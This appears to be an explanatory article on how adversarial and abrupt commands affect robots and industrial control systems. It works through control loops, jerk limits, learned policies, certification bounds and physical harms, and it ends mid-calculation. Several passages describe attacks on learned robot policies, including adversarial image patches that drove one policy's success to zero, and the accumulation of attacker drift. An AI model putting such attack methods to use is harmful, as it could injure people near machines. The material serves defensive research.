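# Protecting robots and industrial control systems against adversarial and abrupt commands

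## How a controller turns readings into motion

A control system is one or more computers that measure a physical process and act on it to hold some quantity at a chosen value. Robot arms, water works, refineries, power stations and railways all depend on control systems. Industrial control systems were once isolated from other computers and used their own protocols and hardware. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the United States standards institute, explains that cheap Ethernet, internet-protocol and wireless devices are now replacing that older equipment, which makes security incidents more likely. On a growing number of robots, a neural network now picks the motion from camera images. Both changes create new ways for wrong numbers to reach a motor or a valve.

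### One trip round the loop

The basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures something about the plant, the control engineering term for the physical thing being controlled, such as a tank or a robot arm. The controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the operator has chosen, and computes a command, which is a number or list of numbers for the actuators. Actuators are the valves, breakers, switches and motors that turn a command into a physical effect. The plant changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats.

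A tank might, for example, have a cross-section of 2 square metres and a steady outflow of 4 litres a second. The set point is a level of 1.50 m, and the sensor reads 1.40 m. A simple controller might hold the inlet valve 40% open at the set point and add 2 percentage points for every centimetre of shortfall, so here it commands 60%. If each per cent of opening lets in 0.1 litres a second, the inflow is 6 litres a second and the level rises by 1 mm a second. One second later the sensor reads 1.401 m, and the next command is 59.8%.

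A robot joint works the same way, but a thousand times faster. Suppose the target angle is 0.500 radians and the joint is at 0.480, turning towards the target at 0.1 rad/s. The controller multiplies the 0.020 rad error by a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, then subtracts a damping term of 10 times the velocity, which leaves a torque of 1 newton-metre. With an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², the joint accelerates at 2 rad/s². After one millisecond it has reached about 0.4801 rad, and the controller repeats the calculation with new readings.

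Engineers call this closed-loop operation because each command changes the reading used to choose the next command. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it heats for its scheduled hour regardless of the building's temperature.

The controller in the joint example needed both an angle and a velocity, but a joint's sensor usually measures only the angle. Dividing the difference between successive angles by the millisecond between them gives a velocity, but a reading error of 0.0001 rad becomes a velocity error of 0.1 rad/s, as large as the velocity itself. Many controllers therefore keep a state estimate, a continually updated best guess of the plant's condition. They usually predict the next reading from the last estimate and the last command, then move the estimate part of the way towards the actual reading. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is called the residual.

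Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, wrote the loop down in a form that suits thinking about attacks. Without the terms for noise and faults, it is:

- plant: x(k+1) = A x(k) + B ũ(k)
- sensors: y(k) = C x(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k (for the joint, its angle and velocity), y(k) is the measurement at the sensor, and the matrices A, B and C describe the physics and the sensors. The controller receives the reading ỹ(k) and computes a command u(k), and the actuator carries out ũ(k). On a healthy system ũ = u and ỹ = y, but they are separate variables because tampering on the network can make them differ. The state estimate uses u and ỹ, so this tampering can affect the estimate as well.

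### Velocity, acceleration and jerk

Position, for a joint, is its angle. Velocity is the rate of change of position, acceleration the rate of change of velocity, and jerk the rate of change of acceleration. A digital controller works in steps, so each of these comes down to a subtraction and a division. Franka Robotics, which makes a seven-joint arm for research, computes them from successive commanded positions q with a time step Δt of 0.001 s:

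- velocity: v(k) = [q(k) − q(k−1)] / Δt
- acceleration: a(k) = [v(k) − v(k−1)] / Δt
- jerk: j(k) = [a(k) − a(k−1)] / Δt

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives velocity limits of 2.62 to 5.26 rad/s for the joints of the company's Research 3 arm, and limits every joint's acceleration to 10 rad/s² and its jerk to 5,000 rad/s³. If the arm is still and the next command asks for 0.5 rad/s, the requested velocity is less than a fifth of the slowest joint's limit. But dividing that change by the 0.001 seconds between commands gives an acceleration of 500 rad/s², 50 times the limit, and dividing by 0.001 again gives a jerk of 500,000 rad/s³, 100 times the limit.

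| Time | Commanded velocity (rad/s) | Implied acceleration (rad/s²) | Implied jerk (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ms | 0.5 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 2 ms | 0.5 | 0 | −500,000 |

Although 0.5 rad/s is an ordinary speed for a joint, reaching it from standstill in one 1 ms cycle requires 50 times the acceleration limit and 100 times the jerk limit, so the arm aborts the motion. Within the limits, a joint can gain only 0.01 rad/s per cycle and needs about 50 ms to reach that speed. Position commands are even more sensitive to jumps. A step of 0.001 rad from standstill, less than a tenth of a degree, implies a velocity of 1 rad/s, an acceleration of 1,000 rad/s² and a jerk of a million rad/s³.

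The command would require an acceleration of 500 rad/s², which no real joint reaches because of inertia and the motor's torque limit. On a machine without such a check, the motor may apply its full torque, at some risk to gears, loads and bystanders.

An abrupt command is one that differs from the previous one by more than the machine or its task can follow safely in one time step. The length of the time step matters as much as the size of the difference. The same 0.5 rad/s change over 20 ms is an acceleration of 25 rad/s², still too much for this arm, but over 100 ms it is 5 rad/s², which is acceptable. What counts as abrupt also depends on the plant. Opening the tank's valve fully at once raises the level by only 3 mm a second, although the flow in the pipe changes as fast as the valve moves.

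### The layers of a modern system

Most systems split this work among layered control loops, with slower loops at the top making decisions and faster loops at the bottom making corrections.

| Layer | Robot arm | Industrial site | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Learned policy or operator, about 1 to 50 commands a second | Operator and supervisory system | Targets or set points |
| Middle | Trajectory generator | Programmable logic controller | Intermediate targets, valve and speed commands |
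| Bottom | Servo loop, often 1,000 cycles a second | Drive | Torque or current for the motor |

The trajectory generator is needed because the policy sends commands more slowly than the servo loop runs. A policy that sends 50 commands a second leaves 20 servo cycles between commands. If those commands went straight to the servo loop, its target would stay the same for 19 cycles and jump on the twentieth. The generator fills in intermediate points, and the servo loop sets the motor torque that keeps the joint on them. In the robot that Zhao, Kumar and colleagues built for *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), the policy's target joint positions go to a faster loop inside the motors. That loop is a PID controller, which corrects according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

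The bottom layer has little time to spare. Franka Robotics estimates that a user's control code for its arm has under 300 microseconds of each millisecond to run, depending on the computer and network card. When a packet arrives late or not at all, the arm's controller extrapolates, assuming constant acceleration or constant torque, and it stops after 20 missed cycles in a row. Any defence added to this loop has to fit into the same 300 microseconds.

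In industry, the supervisory system collects data from a whole site or many sites and sends set points to local controllers. NIST gives polling intervals of 5 and 60 seconds as examples. The local controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs the feedback loop for one part of the process. Below it, a drive regulates the power that reaches a motor. NIST describes nested loops, in which the output of one loop becomes the set point of another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

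In a layered controller, the servo loop tracks any target it receives, and a better loop tracks a false target more accurately. An attacker who gains access below the trajectory generator also bypasses any smoothing it provides.

### Learned policies and action chunks

A policy is a learned controller, nearly always a neural network, that maps observations to commands. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) places the policy in a layer above conventional controllers, which carry out its motion commands.

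Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and the network learns to reproduce their commands. Zhao and colleagues had an operator move a pair of small "leader" arms while larger arms copied them, recorded the demonstrations 50 times a second, and trained the policy on the leaders' joint angles. About ten minutes of demonstrations were enough for 80–90% success on tasks such as slotting a battery into place. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the result is scored, and training shifts the policy towards commands that score better. The software framework in *RLinf-VLA* (2025) does this in simulation. The policy outputs commands, the simulator executes them and returns a new observation, and after enough of these exchanges a training step updates the policy.

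A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. Developers build one by taking a vision-language model that has learned a good deal about the world from web data and training it further on robot data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) collects reported speeds, including 1 to 3 Hz for RT-2 (the first VLA), about 6 Hz for the open model OpenVLA, and control at up to 50 Hz for the later model π0. The humanoid model GR00T N1 sends actions at 120 Hz. According to the survey, these figures come from different hardware and different definitions of speed, so they show the range of speeds but can't be used to rank the models.

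π0 can send 50 commands a second, even though one pass through its network takes 73 ms according to the same survey, because each pass predicts an action chunk, a sequence of future commands from one observation. The policy is written π(A(t) | o(t)), where o(t) holds the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state, and A(t) = [a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1)] is a chunk of H commands. Zhao and colleagues brought chunks into robot imitation learning for a different reason, to reduce compounding errors. Small errors push a robot into situations that its training data never covered, where it makes larger errors. A policy that commits to k commands at a time makes k times fewer decisions, which gives errors fewer chances to build up this way.

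A robot that executes commands in chunks acts on old information. A chunk of 50 commands at 50 Hz lasts one second, and every command in it is based on the observation at the start. Many systems therefore execute only the first part of a chunk before predicting again. According to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), shorter execution can make the robot more responsive, but it requires more computation and produces more switches between chunks that the model generated independently. If the new chunk contains a different motion, the robot jumps at the switch. One remedy is temporal ensembling, which averages the commands that overlapping chunks predict for the same moment. Because abrupt commands also occur without an attacker, a defence that treats every jump as an attack will raise many false alarms.

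### What the numbers in a command mean

A command of 0.3 is meaningless without units and a reference point. It may be an absolute target ("go to 0.3 rad"), a change of position, a velocity or a torque. It may apply to the joints or to the gripper's pose in space. If it specifies a gripper pose, software has to convert it into joint angles. Franka Robotics' robots accept joint positions, joint velocities, gripper poses, gripper velocities and joint torques, all at 1,000 commands a second.

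The effect of a false command depends on the type of command. An attacker can demand a jump of any size with one false absolute position target. A false velocity causes a position error that grows over time, so an excess of 0.1 rad/s for one second leaves the joint 0.1 rad off. A false torque reaches the joint without an inner position loop to correct it. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* that learned manipulation policies seldom output torques because learning them takes too much data.

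Feng and colleagues compared absolute targets with changes of position in more than 13,000 trials on real robots, and changes of position consistently did better. They also found that errors add up when each command in a chunk is relative to the one before it, with the worst case growing in proportion to the chunk's length, but not when each command is relative to the robot's position at the start of the chunk. An error of 0.001 rad in the same direction on each of 50 commands grows to 0.05 rad in the first scheme and stays at 0.001 rad in the second. The comparison covered ordinary prediction errors, but errors introduced by an attacker add up in the same way.

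Smoothness also depends on the type of command. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared four types on a physical Franka arm. Joint velocity commands gave the lowest measured jerk and picked up the object every time. Commands that specified changes in position or pose, which passed through a tuned compliant controller, made collisions milder. These results suggest that the smoothest command type need not be the gentlest on contact, though one arm and two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

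### Inputs that an attacker has chosen

Neural networks add a weakness of their own, usually illustrated with an image classifier, which maps a photograph to a label. An attacker starts with a photograph correctly labelled "cat" and alters every pixel slightly, for example by no more than 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Random changes of that size rarely affect the label, but the attacker chooses changes for their combined effect on the classifier's scores. The label becomes "lorry", while a person still sees the same cat. Formally, given a classifier f and an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than ε at any pixel, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

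Here, δ is an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input x that an attacker chooses, within some limit, so that the model gives a harmful output. For a policy, x is a camera image, an instruction or a set of joint readings, and the output is a command.

An attacker can also use large harmful values, and these need not pass through a neural network. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists sensors, controllers, actuators and the links between them as possible points of attack. Its cases include a radio transmitter that steered a yacht off course with fake GPS signals, and the Stuxnet worm, which reprogrammed PLCs in Iranian nuclear facilities. If the tank's sensor reads half a metre low, a controller that is working perfectly will fill the tank to 2.00 m. A defence must keep the machine and the people near it safe while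 some part of the loop is supplying wrong or malicious values, often before anyone knows which part.

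## How a bad command differs from a wrong label

An attack that makes an image classifier label a photograph of a cat "lorry" doesn't affect how it labels the next photograph. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with attacks on a controller, where the effects of perturbations carry into later steps of a trajectory and compound. Much of the theory of adversarial robustness was developed for classifiers, so its guarantees need reworking before they can help anyone judge a robot arm.

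### Size, direction, timing and duration

A label is usually scored as either right or wrong, so "lorry" and "lamp" are equally bad answers for a cat, but a command can be slightly wrong. If the right joint velocity is 0.20 rad/s, a command of 0.21 rarely matters, while −2.0 drives the joint backwards at ten times the speed. The direction of an error matters as well as its size. For a gripper just above a glass, 5 mm too low is a very different error from 5 mm too high. Timing and duration matter too. A gripper that closes half a second early knocks the part over, and a wrong velocity moves the arm further off course the longer it lasts.

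Labels take on some of these properties once a controller acts on them. In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) object to the common assumption that all prediction errors are equally bad. In their example, a car that uses a camera to classify the weather drives too fast for the road if it mistakes rain for sun, while the opposite error makes it more cautious than necessary. They therefore define a set of safe predictions for each true label. All four weather labels are safe on a sunny day, and only "snow" is safe on a snowy day.

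The harm also depends on where the plant is when the command arrives. Suppose a gripper's target is 5 mm too low. If the right height was 100 mm above the table, the gripper stops at 95 mm and nothing happens. If it was 2 mm, the target is now 3 mm below the table's surface, and a position controller with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre presses down with about 30 N. Schott and colleagues make the same point with a narrow bridge in a grid world. The agent can still recover if an attacker erases nearly all of its observation on open ground, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible.

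Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tried to put numbers on this for simulated manipulation. At a given state he replayed recorded commands twice, adding a small error to the first command of one replay, and fitted the gap between the two runs to

log(gap after j steps) ≈ α + λj.

A positive λ means that the plant amplifies the error. The median λ was 0.009 per step for demonstrations of picking up a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut on a peg. Over the 24-step window, those rates multiply an error by about 1.2 and 1.5. In most states the rate was too small or too uncertain to classify, but among the rest, growth was more common than decay. Growth tended to come early in the window, so extrapolating from the first few steps exaggerates the long-run effect.

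### How command errors add up

The simplest plant with memory is one where each command is a change of position:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k).

If an attacker adds an error e(k) to each command u(k), the position after N steps is x(0) + Σu(k) + Σe(k), so the final error is the sum of the command errors. An extra 0.5 mm per step adds up to 20 mm over 40 steps. In the setup of *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), a full-scale command moves the gripper 50 mm in one step, so 0.5 mm is 1% of the range and is easily mistaken for ordinary imprecision. Attackers can design smooth attacks that exploit this accumulation.

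Random errors partly cancel. If each error is 0.5 mm with a random sign, the typical total after 40 steps is 0.5 × √40, or about 3 mm. An attacker who keeps the sign constant gets 20 mm from errors of the same size, about six times as much, so tolerating random noise doesn't show that a robot can tolerate an attack.

Few plants are pure sums. A slightly more general one is x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k), in which every past error gets multiplied by a at each later step. The same 0.5 mm a step for 40 steps then gives:

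| a | What the plant does with a past error | Error after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | shrinks it by 10% a step | 4.9 mm |
| 1 | keeps it | 20 mm |
| 1.05 | amplifies it by 5% a step | 60 mm |

Absolute position targets are not added together, so a target that is 20 mm off sends the arm 20 mm off, and the next correct target brings it back. The error can end there if the arm hasn't dropped or hit anything in the meantime, but both movements may be abrupt. *SPACE* (2026) describes a compromise in which software adds up a chunk's predicted changes and gives the controller absolute poses. This keeps shortfalls in execution from accumulating, though some tracking error remains. Errors in the predicted changes still add up within the chunk.

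Feng and colleagues got better results in their trials when commands specified changes of position rather than absolute positions, but they acknowledge that noise, delay and tracking errors can then accumulate into drift. An absolute interface is therefore easier to reason about under attack.

### When feedback corrects the error

The 20 mm figure assumed that nothing in the loop responded to the drift. Let a controller now compare the reading y with the target r and command u(k) = K(r − y(k)). With an honest sensor, y = x, and the attacker's constant e still added to every command, the position obeys

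x(k+1) = x(k) + K(r − x(k)) + e.

The error settles at e/K, which is 5 mm for K = 0.1 and e = 0.5 mm, instead of reaching 20 mm and continuing to rise. Once the tampering stops, the error shrinks by 10% per step.

If the sensor is corrupted, feedback instead drives the plant to the wrong state, as with the overfilled tank. If the reading is y = x + δ, the plant settles at r − δ, and a higher gain K, which would have reduced the error from a false command, only gets it there sooner. Feedback corrects a false command when the sensor is accurate, the layer making the correction still has the right goal, the loop shrinks deviations, and there is enough time and free space to recover before the error does damage.

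Learned policies meet these conditions less reliably than the formula suggests. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated policies on noisy object positions and found that they learn to discount the reading. Human demonstrators steer towards the object, so the arm's own position is a clue to where the object is, and the policy blends this clue with the reading. It gives the reading a weight of

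α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the reading noise and V is the error variance of the guess from the arm's position. One kind of policy on the can task had α = 0.25, so a reading that is 10 mm off shifts its estimate by only 2.5 mm.

That apparent robustness comes from a test on recorded states. When the policy controls the arm, it moves a little towards the false position, and the arm's new position then counts as further evidence for the false reading. Until the gripper touches something, a constant offset gives the policy exactly the same inputs as a displaced object would. In all 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks, the closed-loop response to a constant offset was larger than α, and 8 followed the offset fully. Rapidly varying noise is less harmful because the policy can average it out. The experiments used simulated noise and two tasks, but the argument about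 identical inputs doesn't depend on either.

Other results also suggest that a policy's accuracy on recorded data doesn't predict how well it controls a robot. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) removed the arm's state from a policy's inputs. The reduced policy was as accurate as the full one on recorded demonstrations but failed in closed loop. The full policy recovered more than 90% of the reduced policy's failed runs when restarted from snapshots taken just before or at the grasp, while the reduced policy recovered 5.6%. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a policy with centimetre-level error on held-out frames failed every closed-loop episode because the error compounded until the policy commanded a pose the arm couldn't reach.

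Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a version of this difference between labels and commands for a policy's own mistakes. With discrete outputs, such as chess moves, errors compound at most polynomially with the length of the task. With continuous outputs, a smooth, deterministic imitator can make an error exponentially larger than its error on the training data, even on a plant that damps disturbances on its own. This can happen because the demonstrations may fit two different plants, and a feedback rule that stabilises one destabilises the other.

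Their lower bound doesn't cover policies that execute actions in chunks or sample from a complicated distribution, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. In their experiments, chunks help because the plant damps the error while each chunk runs. But Goyal found few states where a simulated arm clearly damps error, and replanning at every step rarely turned error growth into clear decay. Goyal's paper is a single-author preprint, but until someone contradicts it, it seems unwise to count on the plant or the policy to absorb an attacker's error.

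### What a certificate guarantees for one output

The best-known certificate for classifiers uses randomised smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the top label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has p₂, then no change to the image smaller than

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

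can alter the result, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Yang and colleagues extend it to safe sets by taking as runner-up the most likely label outside the set, which gives a larger radius wherever the closest rival was a harmless one.

A numeric output has no equivalent of staying the same, since almost any change to the input moves it a little. The guarantee has to be an interval. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, supplied one for the box coordinates of object detectors. Their percentile smoothing runs the network on noisy copies of the input, sorts the outputs and returns a chosen percentile, usually the median. For any change δ of size below ε, the smoothed output at percentile p stays between two percentiles of the unperturbed output:

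- lower: Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)
- upper: Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

With σ = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the shift ε/σ is 0.4, so Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.345 and Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.655. The attacker can therefore move the smoothed median no further than the 34.5th or 65.5th percentile of the network's outputs on noisy copies of the clean input.

The size of that guarantee in radians per second depends on the policy. Suppose a command can range from −1 to 1, and the outputs on noisy copies are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The median then stays within ±0.02. If the defender averaged the outputs instead, the guarantee would be ±0.31, because the bound for a mean depends on the most extreme values the output could take.

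Now suppose that the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and that 60% of the noisy copies give +0.3 and 40% give −0.3. The median is +0.3, a command the policy would choose, while the mean of 0.06 would steer the robot into the obstacle. But the 34.5th percentile is −0.3, so the certified interval spans both routes and is too wide to be useful.

Anyone relying on such a certificate should first check the size of ε, which measures the change to the whole image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If those values range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 spread evenly over them changes each by less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps, as in the cat example, gives an ε of about 12, and at σ = 0.25 the interval then covers practically every output. Computing time is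 another obstacle, since a hundred noisy copies run one after another would take about 7 seconds at the 73 ms per pass reported for π0.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also bounds the outputs of camera-based policies, but without random smoothing. It computes an enclosure of all the commands that a set of image changes can produce. After training designed to keep the enclosure small, its width was typically 16 times the effect of the strongest attack found. With three other training schemes, the ratio exceeded 500. The true worst case lies between the attack's effect and the enclosure's width, so a wide enclosure may mean that the policy is weak or only that the calculation is loose.

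### From one step to a whole trajectory

A certified interval of ±0.5 mm for each step still allows the arm to be 20 mm off after 40 steps. Each interval is also calculated for a particular observation. Once the arm has left its clean path, the next certificate limits how far the attacker can push the command from the one that suits the new position, but it does not limit how far the arm is from the path it should have followed.

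A further difficulty is that the classifier proof fails against an attacker who watches the robot. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain why in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The proof compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one for the clean input and one for the shifted input. Over several steps, the attacker can see how the robot responded to the earlier noise and choose the next perturbation accordingly, so the attacked inputs no longer have a Gaussian distribution. The attacker can also save perturbations for the moments when a wrong action does the most harm. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters far more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is flying away.

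Kumar and colleagues certify the whole episode instead. Let B be the total size of all the perturbations together, again as the root of a sum of squares. They proved that, for the purposes of the bound, no adaptive attacker does better than one who spends all of B in the first step. If an episode succeeds with probability p under noise alone, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

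With p = 0.95, σ = 0.25 and B = 0.1, the guarantee for one command is 89%. But if an attacker can make a change of size 0.1 at each of 40 steps, then B = 0.1 × √40 = 0.63, and the guarantee for the whole task falls to 19%.

Their experiments covered two Atari games and two classic control tasks, which are very different from factory conditions. On at least two of the four, the guaranteed performance exceeded what an undefended agent achieved under a practical attack. *CROP* (2021) applies percentile smoothing to a trajectory's total reward, but according to *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), its guarantee covers only attackers who do not adapt. Reward is also a questionable target for safety, because a run can score well and still include a collision. The proof by Kumar and colleagues works for any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, so a defender could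 instead certify an outcome such as "the arm never left its permitted area".

### Joining the interval to a controller

Yang and colleagues use a different method to get from a bounded output to a bounded trajectory. They bound a network's estimate to an interval and use a controller designed to handle every value in it. They apply this to keeping a car in its lane. The network uses the camera image to estimate cornering stiffness, the sideways force that a tyre produces per unit of slip angle, which drops on wet or snowy roads. Percentile smoothing turns the estimate into an interval. An L1 adaptive controller then steers the car, continually estimating the mismatch between predicted and actual motion and cancelling it through a low-pass filter. The design procedure picks the highest speed at which the stability conditions hold across the interval.

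The theorem guarantees that the car's state stays within a fixed distance of its ideal course and converges to the behaviour of a reference system. The main condition is that the true stiffness lies inside the interval. To ensure this, the designer needs a known bound β on the smoothed network's error on clean images, and widens the interval to include it. When the stiffness is inside the interval, the theorem holds for perturbations of any size, but permitting larger perturbations widens the interval and lowers the safe speed until, in the limit, the car stops.

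In tests on images from one driving simulator and two road datasets, an attack on the plain regression network raised an instability score from 0 to 200 on all three. With smoothing, the score stayed at 0 and speeds stayed close to those without an attack. A variant that classified the weather or road surface did less well. Its score fell from 200 to about 6 on the simulator images, but only from 37.5 to 19 on one of the road datasets.

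The method suits a quantity such as road friction, which describes the plant and changes slowly. A policy that outputs joint commands directly has no such parameter for a robust controller to handle, unless the designer separates perception from control. *GUARDIAN* (2026) makes this separation at the estimated state. It computes a box containing every state consistent with the possibly altered observation, tests the proposed command against the worst state in the box, and substitutes a safe command if the test fails.

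### Closed-loop measurements from PASA-KV

For most learned policies there is no certificate, and the evidence comes from running attacks. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, attacked world action models, which are policies that build an internal representation of the scene, in some cases predicting how it will change, and generate commands from it. The attacker needs full access to the policy's weights and knows the tasks in advance. The attack is a small patch overlaid on one camera's image, covering about 5% of the view in the main tests. The researchers ran 500 simulated episodes for each policy and condition:

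| Policy | Success without a patch | Success under the most effective patch |
|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 96.8% | 89.2% |

Wu and colleagues tested one trained model of each architecture and developed the attack on FastWAM, so these results do not rank the architectures, and another attack might reverse the order. The results do show that success without an attack predicts little about success under one, since FastWAM and LingBot-VA both succeeded 92.4% of the time without the attack but differed under it. On a physical arm, a separately trained FastWAM policy fell to 0 successes out of 10 on each of three tasks when the patch was inserted digitally into the camera feed.

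A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues separates the patch's direct effect on commands from the effect of the changed trajectory. They ran FastWAM on ten tasks from matched starting states without a patch, with a patch on the first observation only, and with a patch on every observation. At each replan, they compared the policy's commands with those it would give at the same state without the patch (the local difference) and with those from the separate clean run at the same replan number (the closed-loop difference).

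After the one-time patch, the local difference fell back to about the level of a clean run, but the closed-loop difference persisted. The policy was again giving normal commands for where the arm was, but the arm was no longer where the clean run had taken it. This can happen even if the policy has no memory, because the error persists in the plant's state. The closed-loop difference is an imperfect measure of harm, since a run that is only a second late also differs from the clean run at every replan.

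Wu and colleagues also checked whether command error predicts failure. For six other attacks on FastWAM, they averaged the change in commands over ten fixed observations and compared it with task success. Larger command errors generally went with lower success (correlation −0.956), but in 3 of the 15 pairs of attacks, the one with the larger error left the higher success rate. The average ignores the direction and timing of errors, and it included all 32 commands in each chunk although the robot executed only ten. It takes little effort to compute and can help researchers choose which attacks to run, but they still need to run them to measure task success.

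### What to record in a test

A test report that gives only task success omits near misses, and one that gives only command error omits what the plant did with it. Six measures cover most of the differences between a command and a label:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Largest step change | The largest difference between successive commands, per joint or actuator |
| Jerk | The peak value, from commanded and from measured motion |
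| Command deviation | The difference between the attacked and the clean command at the same state |
| Path deviation | The largest distance from the clean path, and the distance at the end |
| Safety violations | The number, size and duration of breaches of limits on speed, force, workspace or distance to people |
| Task success | Successes out of attempts, with and without the attack |

A test that records only step changes and jerk can miss a slow drift, and one that records only the final position can miss a brief jump. For example, if a gripper is controlled 20 times a second, an attacker can add 0.5 mm a step for 40 steps (a drift) or shift an absolute target by 20 mm for a single step (a jump). If the gripper follows exactly, both attacks push it at most 20 mm off its path. The drift adds only 0.5 mm to any step and 4 m/s³ of jerk, but it leaves the gripper 20 mm off at the end. The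 jump adds 20 mm to one step and up to 480 m/s³ of jerk, but the gripper ends in the correct position.

It is best to log commands at both the policy's output and the actuator, since the two can differ. Measuring safety violations also takes more trials than measuring task success. After ten runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about one run in four, at 95% confidence.

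## What abrupt commands do to machines, processes and people

An abrupt command does damage when it changes the speed of something heavy faster than the parts around it can give way. If a mass m moving at speed v runs into something that behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the spring has to absorb the energy ½mv², and the force peaks at

F = v · √(m·k).

The force of an impact is proportional to the speed, and a stiff obstacle produces a larger force than a soft one. The same formula applies to gear teeth, a person's chest and a column of water in a pipe, with other quantities in place of mass and stiffness.

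### Gears, vibration, dropped loads and falls

The controller of the robot joint described earlier applies 100 newton-metres per radian of error. If an attacker moves the joint's target by 0.5 rad in one step, the controller commands another 50 N·m within a millisecond, compared with the 1 N·m it needed before. The gears must carry as much of that torque as the motor can deliver.

A sudden stop can put a heavy load on a robot's gearbox. A motor's rotor turns much faster than the joint, so through a 100:1 gearbox a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² acts like 1 kg·m² at the joint. If the joint hits a rigid fixture at 1 rad/s and the gearbox has a stiffness of 10,000 N·m/rad, the torque peaks at 1 × √(1 × 10,000) = 100 N·m. The rotor's momentum produces this torque, so a limit on motor current doesn't prevent it.

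Sudden commands also make a structure vibrate. A load that arrives all at once bends a lightly damped arm up to twice as far as the same load applied slowly. If the load repeats at the arm's natural frequency, the vibration builds until the arm bends 1/(2ζ) times as far as it would under the slowly applied load, where ζ is the damping ratio. With ζ = 0.02, the arm bends 25 times as far, and if its natural frequency is 10 Hz, most of the build-up takes a second or two.

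The end of a network interruption can act as an abrupt command. In *On cyber-physical attacks in bilateral teleoperation systems*, Munteanu, Muradore and colleagues linked two motor-driven paddles so that one copied the other's movements and sent back the resistance it met. When an attack blocked the network, the remote paddle held its last target. Once messages got through again, the target jumped to the operator's current position, the motor applied a large torque and the paddle oscillated. The operator's paddle also kicked. These were small laboratory devices running at 100 Hz, but any position controller that resumes from an old target will behave similarly.

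A gripper can lose its load at accelerations that do not damage the arm. Two fingers that each press with 30 N can hold 24 N at a friction coefficient of 0.4. A 2 kg part weighs 19.6 N, which leaves enough grip for an upward acceleration of 2.2 m/s². Raising the upward speed by 0.05 m/s within one 20 ms step requires 2.5 m/s², so the part slips.

Walking robots can also fall over. A standing humanoid is roughly an upside-down pendulum, and with its centre of mass at a height h of 0.9 m, a lean it can't correct grows by a factor of 2.7 every √(h/g) = 0.30 s. To stay upright, it has to be able to put its weight on the point

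x + v·√(h/g),

where x is how far the centre of mass is ahead of the ankle and v is its forward speed. If a jerk of the arms leaves the body directly over the ankle but moving at 0.5 m/s, that point is 15 cm ahead. A foot that reaches only 12 cm ahead can't stop the fall, so the robot has to step. If its longest step is 40 cm, it has about 0.7 s to get its foot down. Cutting the power, which stops many arms safely, would make this robot fall, and a 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m releases about 530 joules.

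### A collision worked through

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, cites ISO/TS 15066 for the maximum force and pressure that a collaborative robot, one that works beside people without a fence, may apply to each part of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adopted these limits, which are based on the onset of pain rather than injury. Sustained force on the chest or hand may not exceed 140 N. A brief impact may reach twice that, but the doubling does not apply to the head.

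The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 12 kg. The chest counts as 40 kg behind a spring of 25 N/mm. Because both bodies can move, the mass in the formula is the combined value

μ = (12 × 40) / (12 + 40) = 9.2 kg,
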